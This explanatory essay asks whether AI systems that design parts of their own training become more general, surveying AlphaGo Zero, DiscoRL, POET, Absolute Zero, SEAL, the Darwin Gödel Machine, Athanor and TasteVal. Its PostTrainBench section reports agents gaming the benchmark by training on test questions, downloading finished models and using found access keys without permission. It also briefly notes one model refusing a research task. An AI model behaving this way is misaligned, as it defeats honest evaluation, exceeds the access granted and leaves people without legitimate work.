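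AlphaGo Zero's games changed accordingly. After 3 hours of training it focused on capturing stones, like a human beginner. By 19 hours it was playing for territory and influence, and by 70 hours it could handle several connected battles at once. It learned some things in a different order from people, who are taught early on about "ladders", chains of threatened captures that can run across the whole board. AlphaGo Zero learned these only much later in its training.

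Self-play also worked better than learning from people. Silver and colleagues trained an identical network on human games. That network predicted experts' moves better, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours. Marcus lists the curriculum among the things developers often fix before learning starts, and self-play removes much of the work of setting one.

But people wrote the procedure that produced AlphaGo Zero's curriculum. In each round, the best network so far played 25,000 games against itself, and a new network replaced it only after winning more than 55% of 400 test games. The program did not pick out its own weaknesses, such as ladders, to practise. RCN had no opponent and no comparable progression from easy to hard. Self-play had also provided this kind of curriculum in backgammon long before 2017, so if it blurs the line between narrow and general AI, a backgammon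 program had already done so.

Wadhwa's premise is therefore true of AlphaGo Zero's games and the difficulty of its opponents, and partly true of its search settings. It is false for the rest of AlphaGo Zero's training and for nearly all of RCN's. His inference might still be correct for a system that chose its own goal, data or learning rule, but these two systems can't be used to test that.

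## Which parts of its training can an AI system now set up for itself?

AI systems can now set up most parts of training, but each system handles only some of them and people decide the rest. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero generated its own practice games, and an automatic procedure tuned its search. Researchers have since built systems that design networks, discover learning rules, invent practice tasks, write training data and do much of the work of training another model. In all of these systems, people still chose the goal and the final test.

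### Hyperparameters and architecture

Neural architecture search designs a network by trying variations and keeping the better ones, much as AlphaGo's search was tuned. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Zoph and Le trained one network, the controller, to design others. The controller outputs a design as a series of choices, such as how many pattern detectors each layer has. A program then builds and trains that network and measures its accuracy on examples held back from training. This accuracy is the controller's reward, so choices that led to accurate networks become more likely.

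The search used 800 graphics chips for two weeks, according to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023). The resulting networks were competitive with existing ones on a standard set of small photographs and a standard collection of text. Later versions reduced the computation needed by letting candidate networks share weights. The controller chose only the architecture, while people supplied the available components, the data, the learning rule and the measure of accuracy.

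### The learning rule

Researchers have usually written the learning rules for reinforcement learning by hand. In *Nature*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind described DiscoRL, a rule that a computer found by meta-learning, which means learning part of the training setup from many training runs. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a forerunner from 2020, described an attempt to learn both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from its predictions.

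DiscoRL came out of two nested loops. In the inner loop, agents learn to play games:

1. An agent plays for a while. At each moment it produces a probability for every possible action, along with lists of numbers that have no assigned meaning.
2. A second network, the meta-network, reads a stretch of this play, including the rewards, and produces a target for each of the agent's outputs.
3. Gradient descent moves the agent's parameters so that its outputs come closer to the targets.

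*[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, a summary of the *Nature* paper, gives the agent's loss in simplified form:

loss = D(π̂, π) + D(ŷ, y) + D(ẑ, z) + extra terms

Here π is the agent's list of action probabilities, y and z are the numbers without assigned meaning, and a hat marks the target for each. D measures how far an output is from its target. Suppose an agent gives "left" and "right" a probability of 0.5 each, and the meta-network sets targets of 0.4 and 0.6. The agent then becomes slightly more likely to go right. The meta-network is the learning rule. It starts with random parameters, so its first targets are useless.

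The outer loop improves the meta-network. It estimates how a small change to the rule would have changed the agents' scores by multiplying two effects:

effect of the rule on the score = effect of the rule on the agent's parameters × effect of those parameters on the score

Suppose raising one number in the meta-network by 0.01 would have left one of the agent's parameters 0.002 higher, and each extra 0.001 on that parameter adds 3 points to the agent's score. The change to the rule would have added 6 points, so the outer loop raises the number. The real calculation covers every parameter and a large population of agents, each playing its own game. Once the outer loop stops, the finished rule can train new agents from scratch.

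Oh and colleagues first ran this process on 57 Atari games and called the result Disco57. Agents trained with it reached an interquartile mean of 13.86 on those games, outperforming published rules designed by people. An interquartile mean leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the results and averages the rest, so a few very high scores can't dominate it. If the scale is the usual one for Atari, on which a human tester scores 1, 13.86 is far above human level.

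Games that played no part in the discovery are a fairer test of the rule than the Atari games, because the outer loop had adjusted the rule on those same 57 games. Disco57 beat published methods on ProcGen, a set of games whose levels a program generates, and did respectably at Crafter, a survival game. In the dungeon game NetHack, it used no rewards or subtasks designed for that game and would still have come third in a 2021 competition.

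Oh and colleagues then added ProcGen and DMLab-30, a set of tasks in three-dimensional worlds, to the games used for discovery. The new rule, Disco103, did about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better on everything else. Gains on ProcGen and DMLab-30 were to be expected, since both were now used for discovery, but Disco103 also reached human level in Crafter and came close to MuZero's results in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, neither of which was used. More varied training environments therefore seem to produce a more widely useful rule. Some of the gain may come from extra computation, because Disco103 used 2,048 processor cores for 60 hours, nearly twice the computation of Disco57, which used 1,024 cores for 64 hours.

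DiscoRL replaced a central part of the learning rule, but people still designed the agents' architecture, the form of the loss and the outer loop, and chose the games and what counted as a reward. The evidence comes mostly from games with a fixed set of actions, and doesn't yet cover robots, which have to choose how far and how hard to move.

Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that learned rules often transfer poorly to new environments. They compared several ways of finding such rules, including asking a language model to write them as code. The language model needed to test only tens of candidates, whereas an earlier search that mutated programs at random evaluated 30,000. But the language model worked well only when it could start from a good rule that people had already written. DiscoRL's meta-network started from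 random numbers but used much more computation.

### A learned rule among other learners

The games used to discover Disco103 each had only one learning agent. A teammate who is also learning changes the problem, because the best move depends on the teammate's behavior, which may change. Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, tested the rule in this setting against MAPPO, a standard human-designed learning method for teams.

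Disco103, used without changes, did worse than MAPPO in all 24 paired runs on three simple multi-agent tasks. It was also well behind after about 131,000 training steps in a navigation task where two agents must each reach a landmark. After eight times as much training, its average reward was slightly higher than MAPPO's, at 1.83 compared with 1.74. The reward is misleading here because agents earn some of it for getting close. Disco103's teams finished the task in only 68% of attempts, compared with 95% for MAPPO's. With unfamiliar partners, Disco103's rate fell to 46%, while MAPPO's was still 95%.

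Disco103 did better in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen. MAPPO's cooks scored 18.5 with their training partners but averaged only 3.0 with ten unfamiliar ones, and they spent much of their time blocking each other. Disco103's cooks scored 10.0 with the same ten. The discovered rule can be used far outside the single-player games it came from, but it isn't reliably better there than a human-written one.

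### Tasks

In self-play, the opponent improves while the board and the aim of the game stay the same. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) let an algorithm change the environment too. POET trains a simulated two-legged walker to cross obstacle courses in a two-dimensional world, and it creates new courses during training.

POET starts with easy ground and alters the terrain to produce new courses with gaps, stumps and rough patches. It keeps a new course if the current walkers seem likely to master it with some practice, and discards it if it looks too easy or too hard. Each course has its own neural network to control the walker. From time to time, POET tests each network on the other courses, and if one does better than a course's current network, it replaces that network.

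These exchanges were essential. POET solved courses that a network could not learn by training on them directly from the start. A simpler procedure, which gradually made one course harder until it matched POET's difficult ones, also failed. A walker may need a skill that is easiest to learn on a quite different course. Nobody knows in advance which course that is, so POET trains walkers on many at once.

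People designed the walker, the simulated physics, the kinds of obstacle and the learning rule. POET could therefore generate endless arrangements of stumps and gaps, but every task was still walking. *Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up, acknowledged that the original demonstration still had trouble balancing creativity with optimisation.

A programming language allows a much wider variety of tasks than a strip of terrain. In Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, a language model makes up its own programming puzzles and learns by solving them. Every puzzle comes from a program, an input and the output that the program gives for it. Take a program that reverses a word and adds the number of letters, so that "cat" becomes "tac3". It can supply three types of puzzle:

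| Type | What the model sees | What it has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program and "cat" | The output, "tac3" |
| Abduction | The program and "tac3" | An input that gives this output |
| Induction | Several words with their outputs, and a short description | A program that also works on hidden examples |

The model needs a verifier to check its answers and supply the training signal. In Go this was the rules of the game, and here it is an ordinary Python interpreter, the software that runs Python programs. The interpreter runs each proposed program to find the correct output, and rejects programs that crash, use forbidden packages or give different results when run twice. It then runs the model's solutions to check them. For abduction, where the model must find an input that produces a given output, it accepts any input that works, since there may be several.

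The same model both proposes and solves. As a solver it gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer. As a proposer, its reward depends on how often it can solve the puzzle it has just made up:

reward for proposing = 1 − share of attempts that succeed, or 0 if all of them succeed or all fail

The model's reward for proposing a puzzle is the fraction of its attempts at solving the puzzle that fail, or zero if it always or never succeeds. Zhao and colleagues wanted to favour puzzles of moderate difficulty, but this formula favours the hardest ones that the model can still occasionally solve. With eight attempts, a puzzle solved once earns 0.875 and one solved four times earns 0.5, although puzzles solved half the time are the most informative, just as evenly matched opponents are in self-play.

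The researchers started one 7-billion-parameter model with a single example program, which returns its input unchanged. They then tested it on three coding and six mathematics benchmarks, none of which it had trained on.

| Model | Human-selected problems used in this training | Coding average | Maths average | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model (Qwen2.5-7B-Coder) | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
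| After Absolute Zero | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| CodeR1-12k, trained on coding | 12,000 | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, trained on maths | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |

The improvement in maths is striking because the model had practised only on code. Models trained on coding problems that people had selected gained just 0.65 points in maths on average. The finished models are harder to compare, since the other two started from different versions of Qwen2.5-7B. Open-Reasoner-Zero was still better at maths. Bigger models gained more overall, with 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion parameters and 13.2 for one with 14 billion. Llama 3.1, a model from a different family, gained only 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from training on problems chosen by people.

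"Zero data" describes only this stage of training. The starting model had already learned from a huge amount of text and code, most of it written by people, and could hardly have proposed a sensible program otherwise. Zhao and colleagues chose the three types of puzzle, the reward formulas and Python as the verifier, and the model decided which puzzles to practise on within those limits. The researchers also noticed that the Llama version sometimes produced worrying reasoning, and concluded that such training needs more work on safety.

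### Training data

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) describe SEAL, a method by which a language model writes the data for its own further training. They call each piece of this data, together with any instructions for using it, a "self-edit". They compare the method to the way students often learn more from writing notes on a textbook than from rereading it.

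Like DiscoRL, SEAL has an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", a set of statements that follow from the passage. A training program then adjusts the model's parameters using the self-edit, and the updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it. In the outer loop, the researchers' program compares several self-edits for each passage and trains the model to write more like the one that led to the best answers. The model is therefore rewarded for writing useful self-edits, and the questions are only used to measure how useful they are.

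Zweiger and colleagues ran two rounds of the outer loop, with 50 passages in each. They then measured how many questions a 7-billion-parameter model could answer from memory after studying either one passage or 200 together.

| What the model trained on | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage itself | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and its own notes, before the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
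| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Rereading the passage barely helped, but notes helped a good deal even before the model had learned to write them well. The outer loop added another 7.3 points for single passages and a smaller gain for 200 passages at once. Because the loop had trained only on single passages, the gain with 200 suggests that the model had learned something general about writing good notes.

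In a second experiment, a much smaller model set some of its own hyperparameters for puzzles from ARC, Chollet's test of abstract reasoning. In these puzzles, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must supply the missing half of another pair. For each puzzle, the model chose how to create extra examples, such as by rotating or flipping the grids, and set the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. Its self-edits led to the right answer 72.5% of the time, up from 20% before the outer loop and 0% with no further training. But the test had only eight puzzles, with five attempts at each. The researchers had picked puzzles that the model could solve with the right settings, and it solved all eight with settings designed by people.

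SEAL depends on people for its verifier. Every passage came with questions and correct answers, so the method can't yet learn from an ordinary book that has none. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while it still has access to the passage. The model also gradually forgot earlier passages as it trained on new ones, and it could change only a small part of the training procedure. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up, notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program, but that both projects restricted it to data and hyperparameters and kept the method of updating the model fixed.

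### The system's own code

A language model that works on software usually runs inside an ordinary program, which gives it tools for reading and editing files and feeds the results back to it. The model and this program together are called a coding agent. Since the program is software, the agent can try to improve it.

The idea of a machine that rewrites itself is older. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, would change its own code only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests. Their system starts with one simple coding agent and repeats four steps:

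1. It picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents that score well and have few descendants so far.
2. That agent examines records of its own failures and proposes an improvement.
3. It edits its own code accordingly, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks, and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in Python software. On Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes were ones a sensible engineer might make. For example, the first agent could only view or replace whole files, while a later one could work on particular lines. Other agents attempted a task several times and had a model choose the best result.

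Zhang and colleagues also tested versions that each lacked one of the main ideas. When the original agent made all the changes, progress soon slowed because improved agents never got to make further improvements. Progress was also slower without the archive, because a bad change to the latest agent hampered later changes. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent had scored lower than their parents, and a process that kept only the current best would have discarded them.

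Scores from this kind of search are partly luck, because the process picks the highest of many noisy results. The best agent scored 38% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used for selection, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The SWE-bench score of 50% also comes from tasks used in the search, so it may be somewhat too high. The improvements were still real, because they carried over to conditions that weren't part of the search. The redesigned code raised the SWE-bench score from 19% to 59.5% with a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent developed on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, close to the 30.7% of the agent developed there. The benefit was much smaller for the agent developed on Polyglot, which raised the SWE-bench score from 20% to 24.5%.

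The Darwin Gödel Machine did not set up training in the strict sense, because the language model's parameters never changed. Zhang and colleagues say that an agent could in principle rewrite the script that trains its model, but they left this for later because of the cost. People also wrote the benchmarks and the procedure for choosing agents, which the system could not alter. Later projects have varied the procedure. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how well its descendants do, and an agent that rewrites its own tools during a task.

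### Training another model

By 2026, coding agents were good enough for researchers to give them a whole training job. The usual test is post-training, the stage that turns a base language model, which only continues text, into one that follows instructions and solves problems. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gave agents ten hours and one graphics chip to improve a small base model's score on a benchmark. In one case, an agent running on GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained a model to score 89% on a test of using software tools, while the version post-trained by the model's developer scored 67%.

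That is less impressive than it sounds, because the agent had to prepare its model for only one test, while the developer's model had to handle many kinds of task. Agents also sometimes cheated by training on the test questions, downloading a finished model instead of training one, or using access keys they had found to generate data without permission. A system that sets up training can raise its score by undermining the evaluation, so someone else has to protect the evaluation. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), a later test that covers maths, science, medicine, finance and code, gives agents no access to the final benchmarks.

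*PostTrainBench* prescribed little beyond the goal and the limits, but more guidance can help. In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) turned what experienced people know about planning, preparing data and running stable training jobs into procedures and rules for the agent. With this help, the score of an agent based on DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 12.13 to 19.58. The agent still did the work, but people had supplied more of the method.

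*Athanor* (2026) leaves the widest range of training tasks to the AI system. Four agents spent 104 hours post-training Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, and matched the average performance of the developer's own post-trained version, this time across several domains. The agents read datasets, built training data, modified the learning algorithms, tuned hyperparameters and decided what to try next. They could not use a stronger model as a teacher. They succeeded mostly by recombining known methods, such as training on public examples of reasoning and averaging the weights of each other's models, although one agent introduced a change to the reinforcement learning.

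People provided the base model, the public data, the goal and the computers. The agents were large commercial models, and the experiment did not change them. They set up the training of a much smaller model. This is good evidence that AI systems can set up training, but only indirect evidence about whether they could do it for a model as capable as themselves.

### Deciding which experiments to run

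Running a training job takes a lot of routine programming, so an agent might succeed by programming well without having much idea what to try. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates research judgment from programming skill. The model under test describes an experiment in words, and a fixed coding agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The model then interprets the report and plans the next experiment. This continues until it has used 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip, or 120 hours have passed.

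There are eight research tasks, such as choosing data for a new language model or making a model resist malicious prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 people with relevant research experience, at least two per task, and gave them the same coding agent and the same limits. The best human attempt at each task became the standard. The main measure is the "compute multiplier":

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs for a score ÷ computing time the model needs for the same score

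If the expert finishes with a certain score after 40 hours and the model reaches the same score in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, so it was more than twice as efficient with experiments as the best expert attempts. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results differ so much between tasks. Opus 5.5 also refused one of the eight tasks, so its average covers only seven.

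The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. The multiplier can grow faster because, for a model that overtakes the expert, it measures only how soon the model drew level. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

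Jaffe and Sherburn had another model sort 540 of the models' submissions by novelty. Most either tuned a known recipe or combined published ones, a few changed a published component, and none contained a component new to the literature. A search through about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs found none either. The experts' submissions also contained no new components, so this doesn't show that models are less inventive than people under the same conditions. The experts were better at judging whether a result meant anything. The strongest of them first measured how much scores varied by chance and then ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 seldom repeated an experiment.

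People still did much of the setup, choosing the problems, supplying the data and writing the scoring program. The leading models' final submissions contained no cheating, partly because Jaffe and Sherburn designed the prompts and tasks to discourage it. In four tasks they also hid the scoring program, which is closer to real research, where researchers aren't given a perfect measure of progress. The two models tested this way built their own evaluation sets in almost every run. Their efficiency fell by roughly half, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled what it expected in the hidden test. The older Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, but scores on that part often predicted the real scores poorly.

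| System | What the system set | What people still set | Tasks tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture search | Architecture | Available components, data, learning rule, measure of accuracy | Small photographs; text |
| DiscoRL | Most of the learning rule | Agents' architecture, games, rewards, outer loop | Video games and puzzles; some teamwork tasks |
| POET | Obstacle courses and their order | Walker, kinds of obstacle, goal, learning rule | Walking in two dimensions |
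| Absolute Zero | Practice puzzles | Starting model, types of puzzle, rewards, Python as verifier | Coding and maths |
| SEAL | Training text; in one experiment, some hyperparameters | Passages, questions and answers, learning rule | Recalling passages; eight grid puzzles |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Program around the language model | Language model, benchmarks, procedure for choosing agents | Programming |
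| *Athanor* | Another model's training data, algorithms and hyperparameters | Base model, goal, limits on methods | Post-training one small model for several domains |
| Opus 5.5 in *TasteVal* | Experiments and the conclusions from them | Problems, data, scoring, coding agent | Seven AI research tasks |

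## Does setting up its own training make a system more general?

An AI system does not become more general just by setting up its own training. Doing so can reduce the work people have to do for each new task, which is valuable but is not the same as generality. There are two arguments for a closer connection. One is based on defining narrowness as dependence on people. The other is that automating the whole training setup is the most likely way to build an AGI.

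### Narrowness as dependence on people

Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, calls a system narrow if people have to adapt it when circumstances change, and less narrow if it can adapt itself. The more settings people must tune for each task, the narrower the system. Kriuk proposes a stage between narrow AI and AGI, called "artificial adaptive intelligence", in which systems do well on varied tasks without any such tuning. This is one independent author's proposal, in a book that reports no experiments.

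Kriuk measures progress towards this stage with an adaptivity index:

adaptivity index = (1 − h ÷ h_max) × ρ

Here h is the average number of settings that people must choose before the system can do a task, h_max is the number for a specialist system that people tune by hand, and ρ is the system's performance as a share of the specialist's. If the specialist needs 50 settings, and a second system needs 5 and does 95% as well, the second system's index is (1 − 0.1) × 0.95, or about 0.86. A system that needs as many settings as the specialist scores 0, however well it performs.

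Kriuk counts every human choice, including the architecture and any default value that a programmer left in a software library years ago, so developers can't make a system look independent by hiding its settings. Kriuk admits that every existing system has human-chosen settings and that some matter more than others, so a fair count must weight them, and someone has to choose the weights.

The index depends on which tasks it covers. A program that solves one family of equations and picks all its own settings could score close to 1 on that family and be useless for anything else. Kriuk classes most large language models as narrow, although they can do hundreds of tasks, because people adapt them with prompts and further training. Kriuk accepts both points and writes that "adaptivity is not generality". If narrowness just means dependence on people, a system that sets up its own training is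 less narrow by definition, but it may not be able to do more tasks.

The book also makes a substantive argument that many of the abilities current systems lack, such as coping with unfamiliar situations or learning a new task without forgetting old ones, are ways of adapting without help. An AGI would need these abilities, but a system could have them within a single field, so they are not enough to make it general.

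### An algorithm that produces general AI

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, proposed building an "AI-generating algorithm" that would learn how to produce general AI. It would have to automatically produce the architecture, the learning algorithm and the environments in which the system learns. Most researchers, he wrote, were instead looking for the separate building blocks of intelligence, possibly hundreds of them, and assuming that somebody would eventually fit them together.

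He argues partly from the history of computer vision, which researchers first tried to program by hand. They then designed detectors for edges and textures, and let a learning algorithm work out how to combine them. Since about 2012, networks have learned the whole process from images. These networks usually perform better and are easier to apply to new vision tasks, so less human design went with more generality, at least in the training method. But people still chose the data and the goal for these networks, so the history is weaker evidence about systems that set up their own training.

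His other argument is that natural selection, a simple process that nobody designed, produced the human mind. Clune therefore calls automation the only approach that is certain to be able to work. He says evolution needed "unfathomable amounts of computation", but hopes researchers can find out which parts of the process mattered and leave out the rest. He thought his approach was more likely than the usual one to reach general AI first, but was very unsure.

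Evolution produced general intelligence without a designer, which proves that this is possible but not that it is likely. It also produced millions of other species, such as tapeworms and oak trees, without any person setting up their training, and nearly all of them are specialists. Clune himself notes that an algorithm could keep inventing forever and produce only new kinds of music.

### Automatic and still narrow

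Automation can remove people from the setup without changing the system's range of tasks. Clune reports that by 2019 automatic architecture search had beaten human designers on two standard collections of photographs that experts had worked on for years, but the winning networks still only classified photographs. In one of his own projects, a network learned to make training images for another network that had to recognise handwritten digits. People could not recognise the images, yet the second network learned four times faster from them than from real digits, though it still learned only to tell ten digits apart.

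Self-play has the same limitation. Clune argues that no amount of self-play in Go or simulated football will produce an agent that can drive or write poetry, because the players' environment never changes.

The two properties are therefore independent, as real systems show:

| | Few tasks | Many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| People set up nearly all of the training | Vicarious's CAPTCHA reader | GPT-4 |
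| An automatic process set up an important part of it | Networks from architecture search; POET's walkers | No clear example |

*Athanor*'s agents and Absolute Zero come closest to filling the empty cell. But both worked on language models that could already do many things because of earlier training that people had set up, so their breadth is poor evidence of what self-directed training can do. The cell may be empty only because such systems are so new. GPT-4 and the photograph classifiers show that neither property guarantees the other, but they don't show whether automation makes breadth easier to achieve. That depends partly on three limits.

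### Who chooses the settings of the tuner?

Every automatic procedure has its own settings. When DeepMind tuned AlphaGo's search automatically, people still decided which settings to tune and how to measure success. A second procedure could make those decisions, but it would need settings too. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes this as an infinite regress, in which each new level only moves the problem up.

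Kriuk proposes counting the designers' choices along with the system's own settings, but leaving out choices that the research community made over decades and now shares. This makes comparisons possible, but two people could reasonably leave out different choices and get different counts.

*Hyperagents* tries to avoid the stack of levels by merging the program that does the tasks with the program that improves it, and letting the combined program rewrite all of itself. The design builds on the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents improved their own code. That worked partly because their task was also programming, so an agent that got better at its task also got better at improving itself. *Hyperagents* suggests that this probably wouldn't hold for other kinds of task, and an agent that learned to translate poetry well would have no obvious advantage in rewriting its own code. The new system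 still explores variants in the way that the Darwin Gödel Machine's designers chose, so it shortens the regress but doesn't eliminate it.

A better reply is that settings may matter less the higher up they are. *Gradient Descent* (2019) tested this with towers of optimisers, in which each level adjusts the step size of the level below. People chose only the starting values. Each extra level made the results about ten times less sensitive to that choice, until the benefit flattened out after five or six levels. For example, if ordinary training worked with a starting step as small as 0.01, adding a level might make 0.001 work too. People can therefore choose the starting values less carefully, but they still have to avoid a step that is much too large. The method didn't help in that case, probably because the parameters then jump about too wildly to give a useful signal for correcting the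 step size.

People face the same regress. A student who plans her own studies did not choose her brain or the curiosity that makes her want to study. If general intelligence required choosing every setting, nobody would have it. The regress means that no system is completely independent of its designers, but it doesn't prevent a system from being general.

### Which environments?

A learning rule discovered through meta-learning depends on the environments used to discover it. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* reports a rule discovered entirely on toy problems, such as collecting objects on a small grid. The rule beat a standard human-designed method on most of those problems and, surprisingly, agents trained with it also learned to play a number of Atari games. But people had to choose the learning rate and similar settings by hand for each unfamiliar environment. The rule's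 successor, DiscoRL, also depended on the games that Oh and colleagues selected.

Goldie and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they compared ways of discovering such rules. One learned optimiser did well in the games used to discover it but overfitted to them. A simpler rule proposed by a language model did better in new environments. However, it barely differed from the human-designed rule it started from, and it used a learning rate tuned separately for each environment.

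Some dependence is unavoidable, since the No Free Lunch theorem implies that no learner can do well without assumptions that suit its tasks. A natural next step is to automate the choice of environments too. In *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design*, Jackson, Jiang and colleagues (2023) used a program to generate grid worlds in which the current learning rule did much worse than a reference method, so the rule trained where it was weakest. Although it trained only on grid worlds, it did significantly better on Atari games than the earlier rule learned from toy problems.

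*GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) replaced human-designed games with random ones. In each game, a neural network with random parameters determines how a list of 32 numbers changes when the player picks one of four actions. Half of the reward depends on agreeing with a randomly generated strategy, and half on reaching states that another random network scores highly. A computer can generate any number of these games. Gaspard used sixteen of them to discover a learning rule with DiscoRL's method.

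The rule did better than its untrained version on all 26 test games, including six human-designed ones. It did best on games like those it was trained on. On four new random games, it closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN, the method behind DeepMind's 2015 Atari program. It scored below DQN on all six human-designed games. In a game about landing a spacecraft, for example, agents averaged −185 points with the untrained rule, 47 with the new rule, 94 with DiscoRL's published rule, and 188 with DQN.

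This was a single run with far less training than DiscoRL had, so Gaspard can't tell whether the rule needed more varied games or just more practice. The training also still depended on human choices, because people had designed the generator instead of the games. A program kept only the games in which a close relative of DQN could learn to beat simple fixed patterns of play.

Clune's suggestion to connect the generator to the real world through the internet is more promising. The generator could then set tasks such as classifying real photographs, imitating skills from videos and solving problems in textbooks. These would be much closer to what people care about than random games or grids. But a textbook problem is useful for training only if something can check the answer.

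### Tasks that nobody can mark

AlphaGo Zero could use the rules of Go to determine who had won, and Absolute Zero could check its answers with a Python interpreter. Many real tasks have no such verifier. It may take years to find out whether a lawyer's advice on a divorce was good, and even then experts may disagree. Rocket design, Scott Alexander's example of something that AlphaZero couldn't learn, also lacks such a verifier. A physics simulator could check some designs, but someone has to build it, and a system that trains on it will learn to exploit the simulator's errors.

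The difficulty returns when a system has to choose its own tasks, because it needs a standard for what counts as a good choice. Rewarding a generator for producing general intelligence would require a definition and a test of it, and Clune points out that even a good test could be useless for most of the process. Nobody could breed intelligent life from bacteria by selecting those with the highest IQ scores, since they would all score zero. A measure can also steer work away from what would eventually succeed. Engineers paid only to heat food faster would probably not have worked on radar, which led to the microwave oven.

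Clune tentatively proposes rewarding an environment when agents from other environments learn it faster than beginners do but still have something to learn there. Faster learning suggests that the environment has something in common with earlier tasks. Rewarding environments this way avoids having to measure general intelligence, though each environment still needs a way to score its agents. He says he doesn't have the answer, and he expected none of his ideas to work without much more research.

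The best reply is that people learn without perfect verifiers. A young lawyer learns from judges, clients and colleagues, all of whom are sometimes wrong. AI systems can also use imperfect checks. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests of research judgment, models still made progress when they had to build their own tests. But those tasks had a definite score, which the researchers had hidden. It is much less clear how well the same approach works when no agreed score exists. The lack of an agreed score matters more for generality than the regress does, because it restricts which tasks a system can train itself to do.

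### Two meanings of "blur"

Wadhwa wrote that AlphaGo Zero and the CAPTCHA reader were blurring the line between narrow and general AI. He could have meant that the trained systems can do more kinds of task, or that the training methods can be applied to new tasks with less human work.

AlphaZero and DiscoRL support only the claim that the training method is general, since each network or agent still plays only the game it trained on. Absolute Zero is better evidence that the trained system itself can become more general, because a model that practised only on programming puzzles also improved at mathematics. A system can also be general without a general training method. A language model may do a great many tasks even though its developers worked for years on its training and would have to repeat much of that work for a different kind of system.

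### A test

Kriuk suggests measuring how well a system does in new domains for a given budget of examples and human decisions. With a few additions, this could test both claims:

1. Take two copies of one model and train them on familiar tasks with equal computing time. People set up the training of one copy, and the other copy sets up its own.
2. Outsiders then announce several domains that neither the systems nor their developers have prepared for. Some should resemble the familiar tasks and some should not.
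3. Examiners test both copies in the new domains at once, before any further training. This shows whether either trained system is more general.
4. Both copies then train for each new domain with the same number of examples, the same computing time and the same deadline. Observers count every human intervention, such as collecting data, changing a setting, restarting a failed run or writing a program to score practice answers. This tests the training method.
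5. Examiners score the results on hidden questions, and repeat the earlier tasks to see what each copy has forgotten.

Using copies of one model matters because otherwise a better result might only mean that one team started with a better model. Telling a system its goal should not count as an intervention, since even a human expert has to be told what the job is. Recording hours would also be sensible, because changing a number takes seconds and writing a good scoring program can take weeks.

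Kriuk would prefer a system that needs many examples and no human decisions to one that needs few examples and many decisions. This is reasonable where examples are easy to get. For a disease with only forty recorded cases, the second system is the better choice, so the results should show the number of examples and the number of human decisions separately.

The numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose that before any further training, the copy that people trained averages 30% of a human-built specialist's performance in four new domains, and the copy that trained itself averages 31%. After training for each domain, the results are:

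| Domain | People set up training: score | Interventions | System sets up training: score | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading old handwriting | 92% | 40 | 90% | 4 |
| Scheduling hospital porters | 88% | 35 | 87% | 3 |
| Forecasting crop disease | 85% | 45 | 83% | 5 |
| Settling disputes between neighbours | 60% | 40 | 40% | 8 |
| Average | 81% | 40 | 75% | 5 |

The early scores of 30% and 31% give no real evidence that self-directed training produced a more general system. If 80% is a pass, both methods pass in the same three domains. Both fail at settling disputes, where a good answer is hard to define, and the system that sets up its own training falls further short. Its advantage is that it needs an eighth as many interventions.

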